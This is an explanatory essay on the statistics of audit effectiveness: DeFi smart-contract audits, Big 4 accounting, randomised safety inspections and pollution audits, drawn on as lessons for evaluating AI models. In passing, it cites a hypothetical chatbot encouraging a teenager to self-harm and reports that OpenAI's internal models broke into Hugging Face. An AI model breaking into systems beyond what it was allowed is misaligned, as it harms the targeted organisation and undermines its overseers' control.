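An audit's scope is the set of components, versions and dates it covers. A DeFi auditor usually reads the smart contracts, but a project also depends on private keys, websites, servers and other companies' software. If an attacker steals a key, the project appears in the statistics as an audited project that was hacked, even though the auditor never looked at how its staff stored their keys.

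Gattermayer and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their dataset covers 135 incidents between 1 January and 29 June 2026, with total losses of $940 million. They found an earlier public audit for 68 incidents and none for 35, and could not tell for the other 32. For the 68, they read every public audit report they could find and checked whether the attack had gone through something an auditor had examined.

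In 46 of the 68 cases, the attack was outside the scope of every audit the researchers found. In 20 it was within the scope of at least one audit, and 2 cases remained unresolved. The out-of-scope incidents included a stolen signing key at Taiko Bridge and a third party's script on the website of Polymarket, a betting market. The 46 incidents accounted for 94.4% of the total losses. Two of them, at Kelp DAO and Drift Protocol, lost $577 million combined, and the share falls to 72.1% without those two.

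Two of the three authors work for ack3, which sells security reviews, and may prefer to find that audits failed because they were too narrow. Only one person classified each case, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have disagreed. The authors write that the dataset "cannot estimate audit effectiveness" because it contains no unhacked projects.

Beyer, who works for the audit firm Oak Security, compared 23,818 findings from 22 audit firms with the 218 hacks, which cost $7.76 billion. Stolen keys, deception and related attacks caused 49.6% of the losses but make up a negligible share of the findings. The 49.6% includes attacks through software suppliers and rigged votes on how to run a project; stolen keys and deception alone caused 43.9%. Errors in a program's logic were the most common finding, at 14.6%, but caused only 3.8% of losses.

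The result for stolen keys supports Beyer's conclusion that code audits are too narrow to cover most of the risk. The result for logic errors is harder to interpret. If auditors find these errors and developers repair them, attackers can't exploit them, so effective audits would also produce many findings and few losses.

Counting incidents outside an audit's scope makes the audit look less effective at preventing the incidents it covers. Suppose that in a group of 100 unaudited projects, attackers hit 10 through flaws in the code and 20 through stolen keys. If code audits prevent half of the attacks through code, 100 similar audited projects will suffer 5 of those attacks and the same 20 key thefts. The relative risk is 5/10, or 0.5, for attacks through code, but 25/30, or 0.83, for all attacks. A project team deciding whether to buy an audit needs both numbers, because customers lose their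 money in either kind of attack.

Removing the out-of-scope incidents from the audited group alone creates the opposite error. In the ack3 data, this would leave 20 audited incidents and 35 unaudited ones, and the relative risk at a 42% audit rate would drop from 2.7 to 0.79. But many of the 35 unaudited projects may also have lost money through stolen keys. A fair comparison would require deciding which of those 35 incidents an ordinary audit would have covered.

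Scope matters even more when researchers count money instead of incidents, because a few hacks can make up most of the total. Eight of Beyer's 218 incidents caused 50.6% of the losses. The largest was the theft of about $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, in which attackers tricked staff into approving a disguised change to a contract. Beyer counts Bybit as audited because the contract had been audited, although the system staff used to approve transactions had not. This classification puts audited projects' share of all losses at 55%. If Bybit counted as unaudited, the share would fall to about 37%.

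An AI audit can be just as narrow. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a chatbot can help make biological weapons, and the chatbot later encourages a teenager to self-harm. The model was audited, but not for that kind of harm. Williams and Scurrell argue that even rigorous evaluations will miss most harms if they assume a typical adult user. Researchers can match incidents with audits only if the reports on both specify the model version, the type of harm, the users and the tools involved. Current records lack much of this detail. None of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* establishes which tools the agent had access to.

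### Timing

Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of DeFi hacks occur within 180 days of launch, so a project without an early audit may be hacked before it can get an audit. An analyst who sorts projects by whether they ever had an audit will count all of these early victims as unaudited.

The error can be very large. Suppose 1,000 identical projects launch without audits, and audits have no effect. Attackers hit 80 projects in the first six months. Half of the remaining 920 then get an audit, and attackers later hit 10 projects in each half.

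| Group | Projects | Hacked in the first six months | Hacked later | Share hacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ever audited | 460 | 0 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Never audited | 540 | 80 | 10 | 16.7% |

The useless audits appear to cut the risk by 87%. If the analyst counts only projects still intact at six months, and only hacks after that point, each group has 10 hacks among 460 projects and the error disappears. Landsman and colleagues instead avoid the problem by counting only audits done before launch.

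Zhou and colleagues' fourfold reduction may be inaccurate because they counted attacks up to the end of April 2022 but took the audit records from June 2022. Some victims may have hired an auditor after the attack, which would make audits look worse, while others may have closed down without ever getting an audit, which would have the opposite effect. Telling which error is larger would require the date of each audit.

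Some widely used data don't even include launch dates. *ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, measures smart contract risk by the share of projects without an audit. Its designers also wanted to include each project's age, but DefiLlama's data feed doesn't provide it.

Audits also go out of date as developers change their code, which makes audits look less effective than they are when fresh. In the 20 ack3 cases where the attack lay within an audit's scope, the closest relevant audit was 3 to 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. This doesn't prove that old audits protect less, because the typical audit of an unhacked project may also be 18 months old.

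AI models can change or disappear before an auditor can finish. A moderately deep audit takes months, so a model that causes a serious incident in its second week and then goes offline will probably never have one. An analyst who sorted models by whether they ever had a deep audit would repeat the mistake in the table. Williams and Scurrell describe how developers rapidly deployed, suspended and redeployed frontier models in mid-2026. A model can't harm the public while it is offline, so the records need the dates when each version became available, went offline and returned, as well as the dates of its audits.

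### Detection and reporting

A careful search for problems usually finds more of them. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a medical review, reports how often hospitals found blood clots in patients with head injuries. Hospitals that tested patients only when there was a clinical reason found clots in 5.5%. One hospital that scanned patients on the seventh day found them in 15.1%, and another that scanned twice a week found them in 20.7%. The patients may have differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from the scanning. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites a study in which hospitals with better audits recorded higher infection rates.

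Audited developers may find and report more incidents than others because they monitor better. An auditor may have recommended the monitoring, or a careful developer may already have had it. Either way, the higher count makes audits look worse. The bias reverses if an audited company hides incidents to protect its reputation.

This problem is smaller in DeFi than in AI, because customers notice when their deposits vanish and anyone can see the transaction. A victim of AI-assisted fraud may never learn that AI was involved. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the steps between a harm and its entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and decide that it qualifies.

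Small differences in detection, recording and reporting multiply. Suppose an audited developer's incidents are 25% more likely than an unaudited developer's to get through each of these three steps. They are then 1.95 times as likely to reach the database (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25). If audits halve the true number of incidents, the database will contain almost the same number for both developers.

Current AI records show signs of this bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that its counts follow who publishes, so companies with well-developed disclosure programmes become more visible. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises a similar concern about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of misuse, since a company that invests more in detecting misuse will have more of it to disclose. News coverage adds a further bias towards large, English-speaking developers, according to *Whose Risks Count?*

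Laws that require every developer to report serious incidents would help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that existing databases contain only public or voluntary reports, while the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But developers can report only the incidents they detect, so researchers also need a measure that doesn't depend on developers' monitoring. For example, an outsider could test audited and unaudited products in the same way, as SiteAdvisor did with websites.

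Where such records don't exist, an analyst can at least calculate a range for the relative risk. Suppose audited and unaudited developers have the same amount of use and 10 recorded incidents each. If audited developers report between 80% and 100% of their incidents, they had between 10 and 12.5 incidents. If unaudited developers report between 20% and 100%, they had between 10 and 50. The relative risk could then be from 0.2 to 1.25, so equal counts are compatible with a large benefit or a modest harm.

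### Models that never reach the public

An evaluation may prevent the most harm when it stops a release. But a dataset of released models omits the models that evaluations stopped, so it doesn't include the harm those evaluations prevented. DeFi statistics have the same gap if developers abandon projects after poor audit results. Halborn acknowledges that it has no data on attacks that audits prevented.

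Suppose developers have 200 models ready for release, each with a 5% risk of causing an incident. Evaluators examine 100 of them and stop 20. We would expect 4 incidents from the 80 evaluated models that are released and 5 from the 100 unevaluated models. The evaluations prevented one of the 5 incidents expected from the group they examined, but the rate per released model is 5% in both groups, so comparing rates makes the evaluations appear to have had no effect.

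Harm should therefore be measured per candidate model, meaning any model a developer has trained and might release. The harm per candidate equals the share of candidates released multiplied by the harm per released model. If evaluations stop any models that would have caused harm, a comparison of released models will understate the benefit.

Unpublished audits can create the opposite error. A developer might receive a bad report, keep it private and release the model anyway. Outsiders would then count the model as unaudited, and any incident it caused would make audits look better. Exponential's 68% figure is open to this error because its unaudited group consists of projects without a *published* audit.

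A register of candidate models could correct both errors if developers had to enter each model before its evaluation began. It would record who evaluated the model, what they concluded, and whether the developer released, changed or withheld it. If the developer withheld one version and later released a modified one, the register would need to link the two, since the evaluation may only have delayed the harm. It would also have to track incidents from the first day of internal use, because a model can do damage without being on sale, as OpenAI's internal models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

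## Adjusting for the differences: crypto finance and company accounts

Accurate incident counts don't remove the selection effect. Unless audits were assigned at random, an analyst has to adjust statistically for the differences between the audited and unaudited groups. Landsman and colleagues tried most of the standard methods on the same DeFi data, so their study is a good test of what adjustment can achieve. Their October 2025 draft covers 4,108 projects that launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Attackers hit about 200 of them, and about 4% of all projects were hacked within six months of launch.

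### Riskier projects buy more audits

Many DeFi projects use an oracle, which feeds outside data such as market prices into a smart contract. With other features held fixed, these projects had about 2.2 times the odds of having an audit before launch, and projects that ran on several blockchains had about 1.6 times the odds. Oracles and links between blockchains both give attackers another way in. After six large hacks between 2021 and 2023, the share of new oracle projects that hired one of the best-known auditors rose by 5.1 percentage points relative to other new projects.

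Running on several blockchains was the clearest confounder among the features the researchers measured, because it was related to both audits and hacks, with about 2.2 times the odds of a hack. Other features were linked mainly to one or the other. Lending projects had four times the odds of a hack but were only slightly more likely to buy an audit. Oracles were strongly related to audits but hardly at all to hacks.

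Landsman and colleagues first used logistic regression, which relates the odds of a yes/no outcome to several features at once. The coefficient for having an audit was 0.304, with a standard error of 0.157, so audited projects had e^0.304, or 1.36, times the odds of a hack that unaudited projects had. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 1.84.

The researchers attribute this excess to selection, and compare it to the way neighbourhoods with more crime have more police stations. That is plausible, but the regression already controlled for the measured features. Any remaining selection must have come from features the researchers didn't measure, or measured too crudely, and a method that uses only the same features can't reliably remove it.

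### Matching similar projects

Matching compares audited products with similar unaudited ones. Finding two projects that agree on a dozen features is hard, so Landsman and colleagues reduced the features to one number, the propensity score, which is a project's predicted chance of having an audit. They then paired audited projects with unaudited ones that had nearly the same score. Before matching, 34% of audited projects and 16% of unaudited ones ran on several blockchains. After matching, the figures were 23% and 24%.

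Only 1,425 of the 2,060 audited projects were paired. Judging by the drop from 34% to 23%, the unpaired projects were often the riskier ones. The matched result therefore leaves out many of the projects with the most to gain from an audit, so it isn't quite the average effect across all audited projects.

In the matched sample, the coefficient for hacks fell to 0.145 (standard error 0.173), and the coefficient for losses was 0.090 (0.072). Neither is statistically significant, but that does not rule out an effect. The confidence interval for hacks runs from 18% lower odds to 62% higher odds.

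If matching removed the confounding, this interval rules out the idea that the average audit halves a project's risk of being hacked, but audits could still halve the attacks they are meant to prevent. In the earlier example, stolen keys caused two-thirds of the attacks, so halving the rest cut the total by only 17%, which is just inside the interval.

Landsman and colleagues matched projects partly on their deposits one day after launch. An audit could already have increased those deposits, since earlier studies they cite found that audits attract customers. Matching on deposits could therefore make audits look worse than they are, just as holding safeguards fixed does.

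### The FBI's advice as an instrument

An instrument can deal with unmeasured confounders because it changes the chance of an audit for reasons unrelated to how risky a project is. In August 2022, the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi project had undergone an independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected this advice to matter most for projects run by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), where customers and investors who hold the project's tokens vote on decisions and can demand an audit. After the announcement, the audit rate rose by 11.3 percentage points more among DAO projects than among others.

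In its simplest form, the method divides the change in hacks by the change in audits. If the hack rate among DAO projects had fallen by half a point relative to other projects, each extra audit would appear to cut the risk by 4.4 points (0.5 ÷ 0.113). The division also magnifies errors, so if hacks among DAO projects rose by one point for a reason unrelated to audits, each audit would appear to raise the risk by almost nine points, more than twice the average risk of a hack.

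Landsman and colleagues used a more elaborate version with a probit model, which resembles logistic regression but uses the normal (bell) curve. Their estimate was 0.382, with a standard error of 1.582. For a project with a 4% risk of a hack without an audit, the 95% interval for the risk with an audit runs from almost zero to 96%. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether audits prevent hacks or cause them.

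The instrument is weak, meaning it changed the audit rate too little, or too unpredictably, to support a reliable estimate. The usual measure of strength is the F-statistic, which for a single instrument is its estimated effect on audits divided by the standard error, squared. Here it is (0.113 ÷ 0.047)², or 5.8, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10.

Landsman and colleagues instead offer an Anderson–Rubin test as reassurance, with a p-value of 0.04. That test checks whether the effect of audits is zero and remains valid when the instrument is weak, but it doesn't measure the instrument's strength. Taken at face value, the result would suggest that audits do have an effect, which contradicts the researchers' conclusion.

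They also argue that the announcement should have affected hacks only by encouraging audits. But the FBI warned in the same announcement that criminals were increasingly exploiting DeFi projects, so token holders who read it may have demanded other protections too.

### Do better-known auditors prevent hacks?

An average over all audits could hide a benefit from the good ones. Landsman and colleagues therefore separated "top-tier" auditors, the three with the largest market share at the time, from smaller firms. Each group had audited about a quarter of the projects. Market share is an imperfect measure of thoroughness, because *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* finds that DeFi auditors can build a reputation partly through advertising.

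The first method was a Heckman correction, which is meant to estimate the influence of unmeasured reasons for buying an audit. The analyst first models each project's chance of having an audit. If a project bought one although the model gave it only a 10% chance, it probably had some unrecorded reason, such as a worried founder. That project gets a correction term of about 1.8, while a project with a 90% chance gets about 0.2. The analyst then adds this term to a regression that covers only audited projects.

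After the correction, projects with a top-tier auditor had 1.19 times the odds of a hack, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.96, which is again compatible with a moderate benefit or a substantial harm.

The correction works best with a variable that affects whether a project buys an audit but not whether attackers succeed. Landsman and colleagues don't identify one, so the correction depends heavily on the assumption that the unmeasured reasons for buying an audit follow a bell curve. It also adjusts only for the decision to have an audit, not for the choice of auditor, so if careful developers prefer top-tier firms, the resulting bias remains.

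#### ChatGPT's release

The next instrument was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues reasoned that projects with public code on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, had programmers who could check their code with ChatGPT, and so had less need for an expensive auditor. After the release, these projects' use of top-tier auditors fell by 17 percentage points relative to other projects.

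The resulting estimate for a top-tier audit was −1.710, with a standard error of 0.323. The model is again a probit, so the estimate is a shift along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and not a change in percentage points. A project with a 4% risk is 1.75 standard deviations below the point where a hack occurs. Moving it another 1.71 away reduces the risk to about 0.03%.

That is possible but not believable, because it would mean that top-tier audits prevent more than 99% of hacks. Even the low end of the interval implies 94%. Yet in the ack3 data, two-thirds of the attacks on audited projects were outside the scope of every audit the researchers found. Landsman and colleagues' list of major hacks includes Ronin, where attackers took control of keys, and BadgerDAO, where they tampered with the website. A review of smart contract code would not have covered either weakness.

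The draft also describes a significant reduction in losses, but its results table gives an estimate of −5.488 with a standard error of 5.145, which is not significant.

ChatGPT may also have changed how safe the code was, whoever audited it. In the researchers' own experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 84% of the known flaws in a set of smart contracts, and the older GPT-3.5 found about 63%. They also found that DeFi developers submitted less code to GitHub on days when ChatGPT had a long outage. These results support the idea that ChatGPT could replace some of an auditor's work, but they also suggest it affected the code directly.

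The bias could go in either direction. If ChatGPT made the GitHub projects safer while they were hiring fewer top-tier auditors, the estimate would understate how much those auditors help. If ChatGPT introduced new faults or helped attackers search public code, the GitHub projects would be hacked more often while hiring fewer top-tier auditors, and the estimate would overstate the auditors' effect.

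Landsman and colleagues respond that any effect the release had on vulnerabilities or attackers' incentives was unrelated to whether a project had code on GitHub. They also argue that projects with and without code on GitHub had followed similar trends in hiring auditors before the release. But their test of those earlier trends covers May 2022 to April 2023, and about half of that period falls after the release. The test includes 446 projects, and only about 30 of them would have had public code if the share was the same as in the full sample.

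#### The mix of blockchains

Having code on GitHub is itself a choice, so the researchers built another instrument from the blockchains each project used. They divided blockchains into four groups and calculated what share of earlier projects in each group were DAOs. Each new project's score was the average of these shares, weighted by how its deposits were split among the groups at launch. For example, a project with 60% of its deposits in a group where 12% of earlier projects were DAOs, and 40% in a group where 7% were, would score 10%. Economists call this a Bartik or shift-share instrument.

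Projects with higher scores hired fewer top-tier auditors, perhaps because active communities were already checking code. The estimated effect of a top-tier audit was −1.541, which would reduce a 4% risk to 0.05%. This analysis covers only 192 projects, about eight of which would have been hacked at the average rate.

Landsman and colleagues point out that the scores come from earlier projects, so later hacks can't have influenced them. But if communities on some blockchains check code more closely, they will also find flaws regardless of who audited the project. The instrument would then affect hacks directly, as ChatGPT may have.

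### Bug bounties

Projects can also run a bug bounty programme, which pays independent researchers for each flaw they report, usually after launch. Landsman and colleagues call this a decentralised audit. Among projects of the same type launched on the same blockchains, those with a bounty had a hack risk 0.4 percentage points lower. Comparing the same project at different times gave a difference of 1.7 points. The bounty may not have caused either difference, because a project might start one at the same time as it improves its security in other ways.

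They therefore used the ChatGPT instrument again. It is strong this time, with an F-statistic of 62, because GitHub projects became reliably more likely to run bounties after ChatGPT's release. But the linear model estimates a 27.9 percentage point reduction in the risk of a hack within six months, which is impossible for a typical project because its risk is only about 4% to begin with.

The two ChatGPT analyses also conflict. If the release encouraged bounties, and bounties prevent hacks, then the release affected hacks in some way other than through the choice of auditor, which the analysis of top-tier auditors assumes didn't happen. The estimates also imply opposite changes in hacking. If top-tier audits prevent hacks and the release made them less common, GitHub projects should have had relatively more hacks afterward. If bounties prevent hacks and the release made them more common,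 those projects should have had relatively fewer. The samples differ, so the two findings could both be true, but it's hard to see why hacking would rise in one sample and fall in the other.

The table converts each estimate into the risk for a project that would otherwise have a 4% risk.

| Comparison | Method | Estimated risk | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any audit or none | Regression | 5.3% | 4.0% to 7.1% |
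| Any audit or none | Matching | 4.6% | 3.3% to 6.3% |
| Any audit or none | FBI instrument | 8.6% | Almost 0% to 96% |
| Top-tier or smaller auditor | Heckman correction | 4.7% | 2.9% to 7.5% |
| Top-tier or smaller auditor | ChatGPT instrument | 0.03% | 0.002% to 0.2% |
| Top-tier or smaller auditor | Blockchain instrument | 0.05% | 0.005% to 0.4% |
| Bounty or none | ChatGPT instrument | −24% (impossible) | −50% to 2% |

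Landsman and colleagues acknowledge that no method can completely remove selection from data like theirs. They defend their approach by saying that they used several imperfect methods and looked for agreement. This is sensible if the methods fail for different reasons. But all three results in the table that favour top-tier auditors or bounties come from instruments that probably affected code quality directly, and the size of each is implausible or impossible.

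One author lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* under the title *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*. Lyandres (2024) posted, and later updated, an abstract under this title that is more cautious than the October 2025 draft. It calls the evidence descriptive, reports no significant link between an audit at launch and later hacks, and doesn't mention fewer hacks among the clients of top-tier auditors. It is unclear which version is newer.

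### Do large accounting firms give better audits?

Accounting researchers have a similar dispute about whether the largest audit firms, known as the Big 4 (or Big N, since their number has changed), provide better audits. Many studies concluded that they do. But the firms' clients differ from other companies, and might have more reliable accounts whoever audited them.

In 2011, Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang matched clients of the Big 4 with similar clients of other audit firms. They compared the two groups on three indirect measures of audit quality: discretionary accruals (the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement), the return investors demand from the company, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. After matching, the differences between the Big 4 and other auditors were no longer significant.

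DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, suspected that this result depended on the researchers' matching choices. They tried random combinations of such choices, kept those that made the two groups similar, and compared the groups on four measures of audit quality. Most of these combinations showed higher audit quality for the Big N on most of the measures.

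One such choice is whether to use the same comparison company more than once. Suppose large audit firms have 100 small clients and 300 big ones, while other firms have 300 small clients and 20 big ones. The table shows how many of these companies publish accounts with a serious error.

| Client size | Large audit firms | Other audit firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 6 of 100 (6%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
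| Big | 15 of 300 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

If each company can appear in only one pair, there are 100 pairs of small companies and 20 pairs of big ones. Large audit firms then appear to reduce errors by 3.3 percentage points on average. If companies can appear in several pairs, all 300 big clients can be matched, and the average reduction is 1 point. Both methods compare companies of the same size, but the first gives most weight to small companies and the second to big ones.

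The second method also relies heavily on 20 companies. If one more of them had published an error, the estimated reduction would rise from 1 point to 4.75 points. With the first method, it would rise only from 3.3 to 4.2. A researcher who tried both methods and reported only one could make large audit firms look much better or worse.

Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and colleagues defended their study in a published exchange with DeFond and colleagues. Cready (2020), in *The “Big N” Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, raised a different objection, that Lawrence and colleagues had misinterpreted the loss of statistical significance. An estimate can lose significance because it shrinks, or because matching discards data and makes it less precise. To show that matching explains the Big N advantage, researchers need to show that the estimate itself changed.

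This objection also applies to DeFi. Matching reduced the coefficient for hacks from 0.304 to 0.145, but that drop of 0.159 is about the size of each coefficient's standard error. The change from barely significant to not significant therefore doesn't show that matching removed much bias.

No matching method can make up for a missing confounder. *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* (Chen, Krishnan and colleagues, 2020) used private data from the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants to control for the quality of each company's earnings figures before the audit, an important confounder that earlier studies had omitted. The equivalent for AI would be an independent test of each model's safeguards before its developer started to prepare for an audit.

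### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

When no such measurement exists, an analyst can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain the whole result. Suppose audits do nothing, and careless developers are b times as likely as careful ones to have an incident. Let a be the share of careless developers in the unaudited group divided by their share in the audited group. The gap between the two groups is largest when every unaudited developer is careless. The careless share of the audited group is then 1/a, and the unaudited group's risk divided by the audited group's risk is:

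b ÷ [1 + (b − 1)/a] = ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the answer when both links are equally strong. If a and b both equal E, and R is the observed ratio of the two risks, then E² = R(2E − 1), which gives:

E = R + √(R(R − 1))

If R is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. For the 200 hypothetical developers, with incident rates of 9% and 21%, R is 2.33 and the E-value is about 4.1. A confounder that made incidents 4.1 times as likely and was 4.1 times as common among unaudited developers could explain the whole gap. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger, as in this example, where carelessness was four times as common among unaudited developers and made incidents five times as likely.

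The claim that Cyber Essentials reduces insurance claims by 92% gives an R of 12.5 and an E-value of about 24.5. Few confounders other than the five protections themselves could be that strong.

A large E-value can mislead if the data are sparse. With only 100 developers in each group, the ratio of 9% to 21% has a 95% interval from about 0.21 to 0.89. The E-value for the upper end of that interval is only 1.5, so a fairly weak confounder combined with sampling error could explain the result.

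The same calculation can show how strong a confounder would have to be to hide a benefit. In the matched DeFi sample, audited projects had 1.16 times the odds of a hack, and because hacks are rare, the risk ratio is about the same. If audits halved the risk, confounding must have multiplied the ratio by 2.3 (1.16 ÷ 0.5), which has an E-value of about 4. At the end of the confidence interval most favourable to audits, the E-value is 2.7.

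Lending projects had about four times the odds of a hack, but were only 1.7 times as common among audited projects as among unaudited ones. According to the formula, a confounder like this could change the ratio by a factor of at most 1.4. Running on several blockchains has about the same maximum effect. A hidden confounder would have to be considerably stronger than either of these measured features to conceal a halving of all hacks. The matching result is therefore fairly good evidence that the average DeFi audit doesn't halve hacks, though the riskiest audited projects may be an exception.

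An analyst can't use the E-value to determine whether a strong confounder exists. The E-value also doesn't account for errors in measuring harm. If certified organisations reported only half of their incidents to the insurer, while uncertified ones reported all of theirs, the true ratio behind the 92% figure would be 6.25 instead of 12.5, and the E-value would fall from 24.5 to 12.

Mistakes in dating audits can be even worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical DeFi projects, useless audits appeared to cut the risk by 87% because projects that attackers hit early never had time to be audited. That result has an E-value of about 15, although the example had no confounder.

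## Assigning audits at random

Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences between developers. Assigning audits by lottery also accounts for unmeasured ones, because the draw doesn't depend on how careful or rich a developer is, or how soon it wants to release a model. On average, the developers drawn for an audit would have caused the same harm without one as the developers not drawn. The selection effect is therefore zero, and the difference in harm between the two groups is the effect of the audits.

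In the earlier example of 200 hypothetical developers, half are careful, with a 5% risk of an incident, and half are careless, with a 25% risk. If a lottery picks 100 of them to be audited, we expect 50 of each kind in both groups. If audits halve only the careless developers' risk, we expect 8.75 incidents in the audited group and 15 in the other. The difference of 6.25 per hundred is the true average effect of the audits, compared with the gap of 14.5 when developers chose for themselves whether to be audited.

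Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so a single draw can be uneven. In about 95% of draws, the audited group would contain between 43 and 57 careful developers. With 57, useless audits would appear to prevent 2.8 incidents per hundred. Chance imbalance shrinks as the groups grow, and an ordinary confidence interval accounts for it, but not for selection.

Workplace safety has both kinds of selection. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a below-average injury rate is a condition of joining, as Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. Many of OSHA's ordinary inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces often look more dangerous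 than others.

### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% intervals are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. We converted these intervals from the published figures, which appear to use a logarithmic scale.

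The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims. They avoided the injury logs that OSHA makes employers keep, because inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order better record-keeping, which raises the number of recorded injuries. Levine gives an example from the late 1980s, when reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after OSHA fined a few plants millions of dollars for poor records.

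The study's assignment was not fully random. Levine called it a randomised controlled trial, but CLEAR, the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its workplaces, so they picked comparison firms from the same industry and region. Inspectors had some discretion, so some of those firms may have been selected for inspection and then skipped. If inspectors skipped firms that looked safer, selection would bias the comparison. In the study's favour, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

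### Being drawn for an audit and having one

The same researchers later studied a federal programme for the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, and this time they knew which workplaces the lottery had not selected. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation Arnold Ventures, which helped to fund the work, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected (p = 0.07).

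That 3% is the effect of being assigned an inspection. Inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces drawn. If the draw made no difference to the other 20%, the effect on the workplaces they did visit was 3 ÷ 0.8, or about 4%. Inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not drawn, over the following three years. We can allow for this crudely by dividing the 3% by the 56-point difference in visit rates, which gives 5.4%. But many of the visits to workplaces that were not drawn came late and had less time to prevent injuries.

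*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that an inspection under this programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The longer period and a different treatment of the later visits may each explain part of the difference from the 4% figure.

The division uses the lottery as an instrument. The lottery is a far stronger instrument than the FBI's advice about DeFi audits, because being selected raised the chance of an inspection by at least 56 percentage points.

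Comparing developers who had an audit with those who lost the draw reintroduces selection bias, because some developers who are drawn may refuse. If the lottery draws 100 of the hypothetical developers and 20 of the careless ones refuse the auditor, the 80 who are audited would tend to include a larger share of careful developers than the group that lost the draw.

| Comparison | Incidents prevented per hundred |
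| --- | --- |
| All 100 drawn with all 100 not drawn (effect of assignment) | 3.75 |
| The same difference divided by 0.8 (effect on those audited) | 4.7 |
| The 80 audited with all 100 not drawn | 7.2 |

The last figure is too high because the refusals removed 20 careless developers from only one group. An analyst should therefore keep every developer in the group the lottery assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards.

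A legislator may care more about the first row, since some developers will also evade a legal duty to have an audit. The second row, the effect on the audited, is correct only if being drawn changes harm through the audit alone. A developer would break this condition if it strengthened its safeguards after hearing it had been drawn and then turned the auditor away, because the division would count its improvement as an effect of other developers' audits.

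### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The plants traditionally chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while engineers who measured again soon afterwards found 59%.

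The researchers worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings closely.

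Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The changes cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups at the same time also reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from how auditors behaved, not just from better auditors joining the scheme.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41). This result is much less certain than the one for truthful reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11, with an interval that just includes zero. They argue that the extreme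 readings are real, because those plants had a record of violations.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the regulator was much more likely to threaten the worst polluters. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 50% over.

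Both groups were supposed to have audits, so the experiment compares two ways of auditing and doesn't measure what audits achieve compared with none. It also tested the four changes together, so it can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the change in pay mattered. But that is a comparison over time, not between randomly assigned groups, so something else may have caused the jump. The experiment shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters. This is relevant to AI, where developers also mostly choose their own evaluators, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to who pays.

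### The threat of an audit

An audit can prevent harm before the auditor arrives. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction started, officials told 283 of the villages that auditors would definitely come and read out their findings at a public meeting.

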